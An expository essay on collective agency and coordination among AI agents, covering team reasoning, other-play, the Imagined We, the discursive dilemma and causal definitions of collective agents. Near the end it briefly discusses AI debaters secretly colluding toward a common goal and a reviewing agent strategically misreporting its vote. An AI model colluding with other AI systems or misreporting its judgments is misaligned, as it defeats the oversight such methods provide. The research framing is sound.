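Hakli and Mäkelä discuss a dispute about whether the first two features matter to a perfect reasoner. The philosopher John Pollock argued that an agent can't work out the value of an act that could be the first step of several plans. If creating a new table is the first step of both a plan worth 10 and a plan worth 4, the step has no definite value until the agent has compared the plans and chosen one. Paul Weirich replied that the value of an act already includes the future gains it makes possible, so a rational agent only needs to choose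 the best act. Both accepted that agents with limited time may need to deliberate about plans.

Weirich seems right about an agent working alone. Such an agent can calculate backwards from the last step, assuming that it will choose well later, and so give the new table a value of 10. But with two agents, the value of A's step depends on what B will do later, and B's best choice depends on A. Backward calculation can find two good joint policies without giving A any way to tell which one B is following, which is the Hi-Lo problem spread over many steps.

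### Planning as a group

Hakli and Mäkelä point out that a planner chooses an act because it belongs to the best sequence of acts, much as a team reasoner chooses one because it belongs to the best combination of people's acts. Michael Bratman allows planning but says little about team reasoning, while Raimo Tuomela does the reverse. Hakli and Mäkelä combine the two in what they call we-mode planning, in which the group first settles on the plan that is best for it and each member then derives its own part. They contrast this with bottom-up planning, in which people start with their own plans and adjust them until they fit together, as Bratman's theory allows.

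Hakli and Mäkelä distinguish a plan as a recipe from a plan as a commitment. Members may suggest any number of recipes, but in the we-mode nobody is committed to one until the group accepts it. This distinction is their answer to the objection that a group can't make a plan unless its members make plans first.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue for this approach with a story about paint. Some friends agree to paint a house red the next morning, each bringing a can of red paint. Their settled policy in joint decisions is to prefer oil paint to latex, but this time they forget to choose, and the two kinds don't mix. In the morning each is in a different shop and can't reach the others. A team reasoner sees that it would be best for the group if everyone bought oil paint, and buys it. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, the friends satisfy Bratman's conditions for a shared intention, but Bratman hasn't explained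 how any of them should reason alone in the shop.

They concede that Bratman could add the missing step. If each friend intends that *they* together do what is best for the group, and everyone buying oil paint is the only best combination, each can conclude "I should buy oil." The story also counts in favour of policies, because the friends got into trouble by having only a partial plan, and a complete joint policy would have covered a morning when the phones didn't work.

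In we-mode planning, the members need a common way of ranking plans. They also can't consider every possible plan, so they may consider different ones. If A looks only at plans with fewer than ten steps and B looks at longer ones too, each may find a different "best" plan and carry out its part of it. Several plans may also tie for best. The members then usually need to talk, though one of them can sometimes break the tie by starting on a step that belongs to only one of the tied plans.

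Making the plan public removes some of this uncertainty. In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf (2017) study groups whose members design and publicly adopt a plan. They work out when such a plan coordinates the members and how adopting it changes the decision each member faces.

The earlier example of the old file shows why both questions matter. The program crashes only if Agent A deletes the old file and Agent B uses it instead of the new one. Once the agents have publicly adopted the plan "B uses the new file", A can safely keep the old file or delete it. The plan is partial, but every way of completing it works. "Do any combination that works" is a bad plan because it leaves both choices open. The agents may pick different combinations, so that A deletes the old file while B uses it. A partial plan can therefore safely leave choices to separate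 members only if every combination of those choices works.

### Writing the plan into a policy

A strong reply is that a joint policy could reproduce the behavior of agents who follow a shared plan. Suppose A and B follow such a plan perfectly. At every moment, A's program takes what A has seen, read and done so far and produces A's next action, perhaps with some randomness. A rule that maps histories to probabilities of actions is a policy, so A's program defines a policy, and so does B's. Together, these form a joint policy that would behave just as A and B do.

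Messages fit easily into this construction because sending one is an action and receiving one is an observation. If A proposes dictionaries and B agrees, the exchange becomes part of both agents' histories, and their later actions can depend on it. The same goes for filling in a partial plan, refusing to reopen a question or taking over a partner's step. The construction assumes only that the model includes every message and situation that can arise, and that both agents observe any coin toss they share.

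No shared plan can therefore earn more than the best joint policy. The common reward also gives agents a reason to help and to report when doing so raises that reward. So payoff models can produce the behaviour of agents with a shared plan, although this argument shows only that a suitable policy exists.

A joint policy may explain very little about why an agent acts as it does. Suppose A sends B a description of its tables every evening, either because B needs it or because A has a standing instruction to send it. The two policies could be identical in every situation the developer has modelled. Now suppose the developer sets up a tool that gives B the description automatically. An agent that sent it for B's sake should stop, while one following the standing instruction should carry on. Adding the tool to the model would make the policies differ, but somebody would have to think of the tool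 first. An observer who knew A's plan could have predicted the difference.

Limited computation is a second problem. Real tasks have far more than a million possible histories, too many for an agent to work through one by one. In practice, developers train a neural network that generalises from the histories in its training, and they have to test whether it generalises well. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of poor generalisation. In Overcooked, a benchmark based on a video game, two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. When a human partner put plates on several counters, trained agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they could still do every step the soup required. An agent with a plan for making soup would presumably have coped with the extra plates.

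The last problem is that an agent may meet a partner that has learned a different joint policy. No amount of computation will solve this if several joint policies are equally good, as in the example of the red and green lights.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1.0 and one has a reward of 0.9. The levers have no labels, so the strangers cannot settle on "the first one".

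The usual way to train a team is self-play, in which an algorithm controls both agents and improves them together. The agents quickly settle on one of the 1.0 levers and score 1.0 every time. Another training run may settle on a different 1.0 lever. If a developer pairs one agent from each run, they match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would have scored 0.9 if both had pulled the 0.9 lever, which is the only one an unfamiliar partner can single out. But self-play aimed at the highest team score would never choose that lever.

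Hu and colleagues propose a training method called other-play. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the program randomly relabels the copy's world in ways that make no difference to the rewards. If the agent favours one 1.0 lever, the relabelled copy is equally likely to pull any of the nine. Let q be the probability that each agent pulls the 0.9 lever. Their expected reward is then

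0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

This is 0.11 when q is 0 and 0.9 when q is 1, so the best policy is to always pull the odd lever. The game has the same structure as Thom and colleagues' card experiments, with the odd lever in place of the odd card.

A player who assumes that a partner is equally likely to pull any of the ten levers will wrongly choose a 1.0 lever, because it is worth 0.1 on average and the odd lever only 0.09. Hu and colleagues found that methods based on cognitive hierarchies did not help agents to play with strangers. Similarly, Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent that learns the best response to a population of self-play agents would choose at random among the 1.0 levers, because its partners do. The odd lever is a good choice only if both players look for something that a stranger could also find.

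Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule several designers should all agree on when they build their agents separately. This is a team reasoner's question, put to the designers instead of the agents.

They also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see everyone's cards but their own and help one another with a limited number of hints. Agents trained by self-play scored 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other runs. One agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took this to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the score with new partners to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predicted whether a card was playable raised it further to 22.07, compared with 17.65 for that task without other-play. In a small trial with 20 people, the other-play agent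 and its human partner averaged 15.75, compared with 9.15 for a self-play agent and its partner.

But other-play doesn't always give a unique answer, as Treutlein and colleagues prove. Suppose that in a different set of levers, one gives a reward of 0.9 and two others give 1.8 each. Strangers who both pull the single lever get 0.9, which is also the expected reward if they each choose at random from the pair, since they match half the time. Other-play ranks the two policies equally, so one training run may learn the first and another the second, in which case their agents never match.

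Treutlein and colleagues add a rule for breaking such ties and prove that the result is optimal for a formal version of the problem. But the designers must agree on the rule beforehand, and the research was meant to avoid arbitrary agreements of this kind. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that designers should be allowed to share only the general idea of an algorithm, not its code, parameters or random seeds.

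More recent work suggests that the early experiments mixed up two kinds of failure. Gessler and colleagues noticed that agents in Overcooked often failed with new partners simply because those partners led them into unfamiliar situations. They collected situations from games between differently trained agents and used them as starting points for further self-play, so no agent trained with a stranger. The average score with new partners rose from 59 to 140 in one kitchen and from 138 to 193 in another. Most of the gap between scores with old and new partners had therefore come from narrow training. This supports the defenders of joint policies, since wider experience achieved much of what an explicit plan might have.

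Wider experience of this sort would not help in the lever game, because the agents have to find the same solution. Gessler and colleagues therefore built a new version of the benchmark with hidden recipes and limited views. In some of its kitchens, no fixed policy is enough, so partners have to work out a code during play. Other-play improved some results, but every method they tested struggled with many of the new tasks, especially those that required adapting during play.

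Agents built on language models have an advantage here because they already share a language. Agent A can write "customer records will be dictionaries" to an agent it has never met, without the two having first trained together on what a red light means. Labels that do not affect the payoffs can also help. If the levers had numbers, two copies of one model might well both choose lever 1, since the same option tends to stand out to both. But agents that share a language can still fail to form a common plan, and messages helped the coding agents of Mediratta and colleagues only slightly.

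### Inferring what "we" want

Agents can also look for a common plan in what they have already done. In the Imagined We approach, each agent imagines that a single mind controls the whole group and tries to infer what this mind wants. The mind doesn't exist, but if all the agents imagine it in the same way, they will act as if it did. Each agent repeats these steps:

1. List the goals that "we" might have and give each a probability.
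2. For each goal, work out how one mind controlling everyone would act.
3. Compare this with what everyone has done so far, and raise the probability of the goals that fit.
4. Do one's own part in pursuing the goal that now seems likely.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose two hunters can chase a deer to the north or an equally good one to the south, and each goal starts with a probability of 1/2. A hunter steps north with probability 0.8 if the group wants the northern deer, and with probability 0.2 if it wants the southern one. If the first hunter steps north, the probability of the northern goal rises to 0.8. If the second hunter also steps north, it rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. After two more steps north, it is above 0.99.

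The hunters have therefore settled on a goal that neither proposed and the payoffs did not favour. *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* reports that simulated hunters can converge on a joint intention in this way from a random start. They also tend to keep to their choice if a third deer turns up later, because that deer has no such history in its favour.

In *Exploring an Imagined "We" in Human Collective Hunting*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022) found that people playing a hunting game kept to a common target even when there were many to choose from. *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an "Imagined We"* (2025) compares the Imagined We model with a payoff model in which agents learn from a shared reward. People and Imagined We agents could maintain high team performance, but the reward-sharing agents could not. This is good evidence that a common reward is not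 enough to keep agents on one target. It doesn't rule out joint policies in general, because the Imagined We agents also follow one, though they arrive at it differently.

Bayesian Delegation applies similar reasoning to the division of labour. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) put agents in simulated kitchens where they sometimes had to work together on one task and sometimes split up. Each agent inferred from the others' movements which subtasks they were pursuing, then decided which to work on itself. If a partner walks towards the tomatoes, for instance, it is probably going to chop them, so the agent can work on something else. These agents did better than the alternatives when paired with their own kind, and also coordinated with unfamiliar types of agent.

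*Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends the Imagined We to ambiguous messages. In its simulation, only one agent knows which of several items is the target. That agent can fetch the item itself or name one feature, such as "red". Reaching the target gives both agents 8 points, and each step takes away 1. If the message is "red" and two items are red, the receiver should usually go to the one nearer to itself, because its partner would have fetched the other one without asking.

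In trials with nine items on the board where it was best to communicate, the Imagined We agents achieved 71.5% of the best possible score. Agents that reasoned about the choice of words but not about who should walk achieved 3.7%, and agents that reasoned about who should walk but not about the choice of words achieved 19.4%. Stacy and colleagues argue that agents in a Dec-POMDP need a codebook, fixed in advance, that gives every signal its own meaning. This is a fair description of many trained systems, but a Dec-POMDP also allows policies that respond to "red" differently depending on where everyone is standing, though both agents still need policies that give it the same meaning.

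The same reasoning lets an outsider work out a team's goal. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, modelled a person and a robot fetching one of four coloured gems from a maze of locked doors. For each gem, their program computes a joint plan and works out how likely each move would be under that plan. It also uses the language model GPT-3 to estimate how likely the person would be to give an instruction such as "Can you pass me the blue key?" It combines these likelihoods into a probability for each gem. In 20 scenes, the program's estimates correlated closely (0.96) with the judgements of 120 people. It also settled on the true goal sooner when it had the instruction as well as the moves.

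Ying and colleagues point out that if the person and the robot in their model share one mind, it is unclear why the person has to tell the robot anything. They defend the shared-mind assumption as a useful simplification, because without it an observer would have to track what each partner believes about the other's beliefs.

All of these methods need a list of possible goals or subtasks, which is easy to supply for four gems but hard for a software project. A language model could propose the list, but two models might propose different lists. The agents must also have roughly the same idea of how a sensible group would act.

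The Imagined We methods also assume that there is a "we". Suppose one hunter gives up on the northern deer and runs south for private reasons. The other can interpret this only as a clumsy pursuit of the common goal or as evidence that the goal has changed. It can't conclude that the first hunter has deserted, or complain about it. In version 1 of the repository case, where B cares only about its own ticket, A would still infer a shared goal if it tried to work out what "we" want, because the probabilities of the goals on its list always add up to one. To avoid this mistake, A would have to include the possibility that B has no goal in common with it, and check whether that explains B's changes better.

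## Groups that hold their own beliefs and goals

The single mind in the Imagined We models is imaginary, but the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some real groups, such as companies, courts and states, have beliefs and goals of their own, which may differ from those of their members.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, which function as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which function as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. An agent can meet these conditions without a brain. A shipping company does so when it adopts a forecast of demand and orders ships to meet a profit target, even if its directors privately doubt the forecast. List suggests thinking of group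 agents as artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware instead of electronic hardware.

Two people carrying a sofa share an intention without forming a lasting group agent. List says the same of workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, places joint action between a mere sum of individual attitudes and a full group agent. On this account, people jointly believe something only if all or most of them believe it, whereas a group agent can believe something that most of its members don't.

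A group agent can also keep its identity when its members change. As Shussett reports in *Group Agency*, List and Pettit's 2011 book allows for group agents that form without a shared intention, and some members of a large group agent may not know that the others exist.

### The discursive dilemma

A group agent needs a way to turn its members' judgments into its own. Majority voting, the obvious choice, can fail even when every member is rational.

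Suppose three reviewing agents must decide whether the program in the repository case is ready for release. Let p be "the database layer works" and q be "the interface works". The program is ready only if both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Reviewer 2** | yes | no | no |
| **Reviewer 3** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

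Each reviewer's views are consistent, but the majority view is that the database layer works, that the interface works, and that they don't both work. Reviewers 1 and 2 think the database layer works, and Reviewers 1 and 3 think the interface works, but only Reviewer 1 thinks both do.

Legal scholars discovered this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a more extreme case. Three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so every condition wins by two votes to one, although all three employees oppose giving up the pay rise.

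The votes can be months apart. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against cutting any other spending. Each policy could have a majority, but the party could not carry out all three without borrowing. The problem is therefore more serious for a lasting group agent, which builds up a record of past judgments, than for two people moving a sofa.

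### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that many other procedures have the same defect. Their theorem covers any group of two or more members who judge at least p, q, "p and q", and the negation of "p and q". It places three conditions on the procedure:

- **Universal domain.** The procedure accepts every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
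- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The group's judgments must also be complete, consistent and deductively closed. Completeness means that the group accepts each proposition under consideration or its negation, and consistency means that it never accepts both. Deductive closure means that it accepts every proposition under consideration that follows from those it accepts. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet the three earlier conditions and always produce such judgments.

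The three reviewers are enough to show why. In the table, p, q and the negation of "p and q" each have two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat them alike, so it must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q". But p follows from "p and q", and the group has not accepted p.

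The same argument works for any larger odd number of reviewers. Adding them in pairs, with one member accepting both p and q and the other rejecting both, keeps the three totals equal. In an even-numbered group, "p and q" and its negation can have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither. The proof does not depend on the number of votes needed to win, so requiring two-thirds or unanimity does not help.

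### What consistency costs

The reviewers could vote only on p and q, and then deduce whether the program is ready. They would accept both premises and release it. This gives up systematicity, because the group settles p and q by voting but "p and q" by deduction. It also means releasing a program that two of the three reviewers think is broken. In the pay case, the employees would give up a rise that they all want to keep.

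Deciding on the premises also gives members a reason to misreport their judgments. Reviewer 2 thinks the database layer works but wants to stop the release because of the interface. It can block the release by voting against the database layer as well, so that p loses. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that if a procedure accepts every combination of rational judgments and lets votes on one issue affect the result on another, some member can sometimes manipulate it in this way.

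The best procedure may depend on which mistake is worse. Suppose each reviewer judges each part correctly 80% of the time, and all these judgments are independent. If both parts work, the reviewers correctly approve the program about 80% of the time when they vote on the premises, but only 70% of the time when they vote directly on "p and q". If only one part works, they wrongly approve the program about 9% of the time when they vote on the premises and 7% when they vote directly. A developer who fears a bad release much more than a delay might prefer the direct vote, though the group would then have no agreed reason for its decision.

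Alternatively, the group could adopt all the judgments of one member. It would then approve the program if that member is Reviewer 1, but not if it is Reviewer 2 or 3. The result is consistent because each reviewer is consistent, but it violates anonymity and ignores what the other two know. It also weakens the case for a group agent, since the group's beliefs are then one member's beliefs. List and Pettit mention a milder version, in which the chosen member decides only when the votes conflict, and the others can appeal.

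A group can also require more than a bare majority. With three propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, a threshold of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency. For three reviewers this means unanimity, so in the example they would reach no judgment. Discussion might help by bringing the members' views closer together. Majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The three reviewers cannot do this because each disagrees with the other two on one proposition, so all three would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

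### Voting and merging among AI agents

Developers who combine answers from several language models face the same choice. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Majority Voting* that standard majority voting treats all answers equally, although some models are better than others and their errors may be correlated. Their alternatives take these differences and correlations into account, and produced better answers in their tests.

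Giving better models more weight doesn't by itself remove the dilemma. If the three reviewers have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, any two still outweigh the third, so the group reaches the same inconsistent judgments. Weighting guarantees consistency among three members only if one has more than half the total weight, and that member then decides everything.

Some systems explicitly give one agent authority. In the 2026 paper *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, a "representative agent" reads the other agents' answers and has instructions to reach "a single, coherent conclusion". The coherence of the group's judgments then depends on that agent.

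A group's numerical estimates can also be inconsistent. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of their other two estimates. The average estimates are €103,000 per worker and 30 million workers, which imply a total of €3,090 billion, but the average of the experts' totals is about €3,016 billion. The medians, or middle estimates, are inconsistent too. Dietrich and List extend the impossibility result to such cases and name combining the inputs of several AI agents as one application.

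More encouragingly, they prove that the median of the members' judgments becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if members judge independently, are equally reliable, and are each more likely than not to avoid overestimating and more likely than not to avoid underestimating. Inconsistencies then become rare, because the true values are consistent.

Copies of one language model are far from independent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between answers from the same model. N votes with a correlation of ρ are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, so at 0.53, a hundred votes are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that discussion made groups of different models more accurate on tasks that included reviewing papers and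 detecting hidden malicious behaviour by an AI agent, but did not help groups of clones.

Developers therefore face a trade-off. Different models can correct one another, but their disagreements can also produce the inconsistent majorities of the discursive dilemma. Clones that always agree avoid this problem but add little to one another's judgment.

A group of models may also adopt a view that its members do not hold, even when no rule requires it. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) tested nine models, comparing agents' private judgments with those they made after seeing ambiguous public signals from their peers. The signals could lead agents to misjudge what the others privately thought, abandon reliable judgments of their own and converge on an outcome that the group had not privately supported. The employees who vote on premises also reach a conclusion that none of them supports, but they can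 defend it by pointing to the premises, whereas these models were relying on a mistaken belief that their peers agreed.

The experiment did not test whether the group's judgments on linked propositions were consistent. A more direct test of group agency would ask a group about p in one session, q in another and "p and q" in a third, and replace some members between sessions. If the group noticed conflicts with its earlier judgments and revised one of them, it would be maintaining something like beliefs of its own. The experimenter would also have to compare the group with a single model that had access to the same record.

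### Are the members enough?

Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and theorists of international relations do the same with states. List uses these examples to answer the objection that talk of a group's beliefs could be just a useful fiction. If nobody can explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to think it is one. Physicists' need for electromagnetic fields is likewise a reason to think that fields exist. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify as a group agent, because treating them as one agent explains nothing more about what they do.

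The comparison with physics is imperfect, because a group has members whose behaviour might explain everything the group does. Kirk Ludwig's analysis of sentences about groups supports this possibility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a sentence such as "we painted the house" is about the members and requires only one event with several agents, not an additional agent called "we".

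Pettit's reply uses the discursive dilemma. If the employees decide by voting on the premises, the group favours the sacrifice even though every member opposes it, so the group's view on that question cannot be a summary of the members' views. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each member may intend to keep the group rational. Those intentions, together with the votes, would then explain the group's conclusion without a group mind.

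List accepts that members' attitudes may fully determine the group's, but denies that the two can be matched question by question. Nobody can tell whether the reviewers as a group accept "p and q" without knowing how they voted on p and on q. This rules out the simple idea that a group believes whatever most of its members believe, though a more careful individualist can still explain the group's attitudes by including all the votes and the voting rule. The case for a group agent is stronger when an observer can predict many decisions from the group's recorded beliefs and goals, even as its members change.

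AI groups are harder for the individualist to explain in one respect. The reviewing agents don't have to intend to keep the group rational, or even know that they belong to a group, because a short script can collect their votes and derive the conclusion from them. The individualist can appeal to the developer who wrote the script, but still has to include the group's procedure in the explanation, because the developer may have no opinion about whether this program is ready.

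Carol Rovane sets a higher standard for group agents. As Shussett explains, Rovane holds that a real agent deliberates from a point of view and can criticise itself, so it makes sense to ask it to account for its actions. The script does not meet this standard, because it can report that p and q won their votes but cannot check whether the reviewers overlooked something.

The dispute affects who is to blame when things go wrong. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible, along with any members who had knowingly carried out its actions, authorised them or designed the organisation. If the reviewers release a faulty program by voting on the premises, it would be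 odd to blame Reviewer 2, who said the interface was broken, and the developer who chose the voting rule would bear more responsibility.

### Logics for groups

Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, agrees that a group with inconsistent attitudes cannot be an agent, but keeps majority voting and changes the logic. Porello's logic has two kinds of "and". The first requires a single majority that accepts both p and q, and the second requires only a majority for each. A group with separate majorities for p and q may infer only the second kind of "p and q". The reviewers can therefore accept p, accept q and reject the first kind of "p and q" without contradicting themselves.

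They still have to decide whether to release the program. If the release rule uses the first "and", they have no grounds for releasing it, but if it uses the second, they should release it. Adopting both versions can bring back the contradiction.

In *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, Troquard (2025) defines when a group has brought something about together, starting from successful assistance. Agent A successfully assists Agent B in getting tests to pass if B tries to get them to pass and A brings it about that, if B tries, the tests pass. A can successfully assist B even if neither agent brings about the result alone.

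A cohesion network is a diagram of who helps whom. Its arrows connect subgroups, which may be single agents, and every member of the whole group must belong to a subgroup at one end of an arrow. The group cohesively brings about a result if, in at least one permitted network, every arrow represents successful assistance towards that result. When three people lift a piano, for example, each helps the other two. In the *Peanuts* comic strip, Lucy is supposed to hold a football for Charlie Brown to kick, but she usually pulls it away. Charlie tries to kick it, but Lucy does not successfully assist him, so the two do not cohesively bring about a kick. Assistance can also fail without bad intentions, as in one strip where Lucy spoils the kick by holding the ball too tightly.

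In some earlier logics, if a group brings something about, so does every larger group that contains it. Suppose A and B get the program to pass its tests while a third agent, C, sits idle. In those logics, A, B and C together also bring about the result. Troquard's logic blocks this inference because C neither tries nor helps. In other logics, a group never brings about a result if a smaller group within it has done so. Troquard rejects that rule too, so the larger group can also receive credit if its extra members helped.

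The most permissive version of the logic counts a pair as cohesive even if only one agent helps the other. Troquard lets the system's designer decide which networks to permit, so the designer could require A and B to help each other. Even then, the definition describes the pair's actions entirely in terms of what each agent tries to do and brings about. Cohesion in this sense doesn't require the pair to have any beliefs of its own, and the three reviewers could maintain a common record of beliefs without ever helping one another.

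## Detecting a collective agent from behaviour

The three reviewers settle their joint judgments by a voting rule that anyone can read. Many groups have no such rule, or keep it hidden, so an observer can judge them only by their behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a behavioural standard for individuals, under which we may attribute beliefs and goals to something if doing so helps us predict what it will do. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to assume that it wants to win, whereas physical laws are enough to predict where a falling stone will land.

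In *Hierarchical Agency*, a published conversation with the language model Claude, Jan Kulveit extends this standard to groups such as corporations and ant colonies. Kulveit admits to lacking a satisfactory account of what separates these groups from a crowd, and asks for a mathematical theory in which groups and their members are the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" would not qualify, because a contract is not an agent.

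### One agent in place of several

Jørgensen and colleagues propose that, roughly, a group is a collective agent if a simpler model, with one rational agent in place of the whole group, predicts both what the group does and what it would do if somebody changed its circumstances.

The definition starts from a causal game, a diagram of who decides what and what affects what. In the repository case, arrows run from each agent's choice of format to the test result, and from there to the scores. Jørgensen and colleagues give every variable in the diagram a mechanism, a second variable that represents the rule for producing the first. The mechanism behind Agent A's choice is A's policy, and the mechanism behind the test result is the set of tests. If the developer rewrites the tests, A may change its policy, so an arrow also runs from the set of tests to A's policy.

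For each setting of the other mechanisms, a rationality relation lists the policies that a rational agent with a given utility function (which specifies its payoffs) could adopt. Under best-response rationality, these are the policies with the highest expected utility given that setting. A mechanism is an agent, relative to a utility function and a kind of rationality, if in every setting it follows one of the policies listed for that setting.

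Almost anything is an agent under this definition. If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, all policies are equally good, so even a doorstop counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that responds differently to the same observations in at least two settings.

The remaining ingredient is causal abstraction, which says when a simple model is faithful to a detailed one. The modeller matches each variable of the simple model M* with one or more variables of the detailed model M, and supplies two translations. The first, τ, turns detailed outcomes into simple ones. The second, ω, turns changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones. M* is a valid abstraction of M if, for every change y that ω can translate,

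P[S(M; y)](τ(V)) = P[S(M*; ω(y))](V*)

V and V* are the variables of the two models. S(M; y) is the set of solutions of M after the change y, meaning the combinations of policies in which every mechanism fits the others, such as Nash equilibria. P gives the probability of each outcome in each solution. The left side is the result of making the change in the detailed model, working out what every agent does, and then translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the change first and then working out what the single agent does. The two sides must be equal even when y is no change at all, so M* must also predict ordinary behaviour.

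Identical payoffs are not enough to make two players a single agent. Hi-Lo fails this test when each player gives a best response to the other. The detailed model has both of the game's pure equilibria as solutions, but the simple model has only the one where both choose high, because a single agent that controlled both choices would always choose that one.

The result changes under what Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality, where each player chooses as if the other would see its choice and respond as well as possible. Each therefore expects 2 from high and 1 from low, so both choose high, as the single agent would. Neither player in Hi-Lo can see the other's choice, but the definition covers only how agents choose, not whether they are right to choose that way. Team reasoners would also pass, as long as one combination of choices is always uniquely best.

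Two agents that both choose high in ordinary Hi-Lo look like a single agent, but they might not if the payoffs were different. Suppose Agents A and B can each use a dictionary, a list or a table. Two dictionaries score 10, any pairing of lists and tables scores 7, and a dictionary paired with a list or a table scores 0. A single agent controlling both choices would choose two dictionaries. An agent that assumes its partner chooses at random would choose high in Hi-Lo, but here it expects 3.3 from a dictionary and 4.7 from a list or a table, so it avoids the dictionary.

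### The actor and the critic

The definition also settles a puzzle from *Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on how to identify agents in causal models. The puzzle concerns the reinforcement-learning pair from the first section, in which an actor follows a critic's ratings and the critic only predicts the reward. A standard reading of the diagram suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world, yet together they steer it towards reward. *Discovering Agents* noted that one could draw the pair as a single agent, but gave no argument for doing so.

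Suppose the actor can go left or right, and each direction leads to either a red or a blue room. Going left leads to the blue room with probability 0.2, and going right with probability 0.7. The chance of a reward is 0.1 in the red room and 0.9 in the blue one. The critic's most accurate predictions are then

left: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26
right: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66

The actor goes right, and so would a single agent that wanted the reward. Swapping the two rooms' rewards changes the predictions to 0.74 and 0.34, and both go left. The two always match because an accurate critic rates each action by its expected reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model is a valid abstraction for all such probabilities.

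The proof assumes that the critic adjusts fully to every change. A critic trained before the swap would send the actor to the wrong room. If a saboteur made the critic always favour the left, the actor would go left even when the reward was on the right. The single-agent model cannot predict this because it leaves out the critic. The equation covers only changes that ω can translate, so this failure does not refute the abstraction, but it does mean that the pair counts as one agent only relative to a chosen set of changes.

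### Showing that there is no collective agent

For safety, it would be just as useful to show that a group has *not* formed a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first theorem of this kind. It applies to strong abstractions, in which every possible change to the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The single agent in the simple model is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

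- No member's policy ever changes in response to a change elsewhere.
- Whenever two observations differ in the detailed model, they also differ in the simple model.

If the members' policies never change, the group always responds to the same observations in the same way. The second condition then requires the single agent in the simple model to have one fixed policy, which makes it trivial, since a non-trivial agent needs at least two policies.

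A script that stores small files as lists and large files as dictionaries shows why the second condition matters. Its policy never changes. But if the simple model records only that a file has arrived, the script will seem to adapt when customers start sending larger files, because it will produce more dictionaries in response to what looks like the same observation.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results like this to check AI debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other. The method can fail if the debaters secretly work towards a common goal. But the theorem would give no assurance about debaters that adapt their policies to each other, the ones most likely to collude.

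It is also unclear how the first condition applies to a language model whose weights stay fixed. If a prompt announces new rules, one could treat it as an observation and say that the model's policy has not changed, or treat it as the way the model learns that a mechanism has changed and call its response a new policy. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection to *Discovering Agents*, which two of them helped write. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without separate mechanism variables, but the method in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in only one of the drawings.

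### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues use a simulation to study how far what people describe as a country's wants depend on its voting system. Five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, each choose how much to pollute. A citizen benefits from their own country's pollution, q, up to a point, and suffers from the world total, Q. Their utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where a, b and d vary from person to person. The researchers then lower a by different amounts for different people, as a tax or a campaign might.

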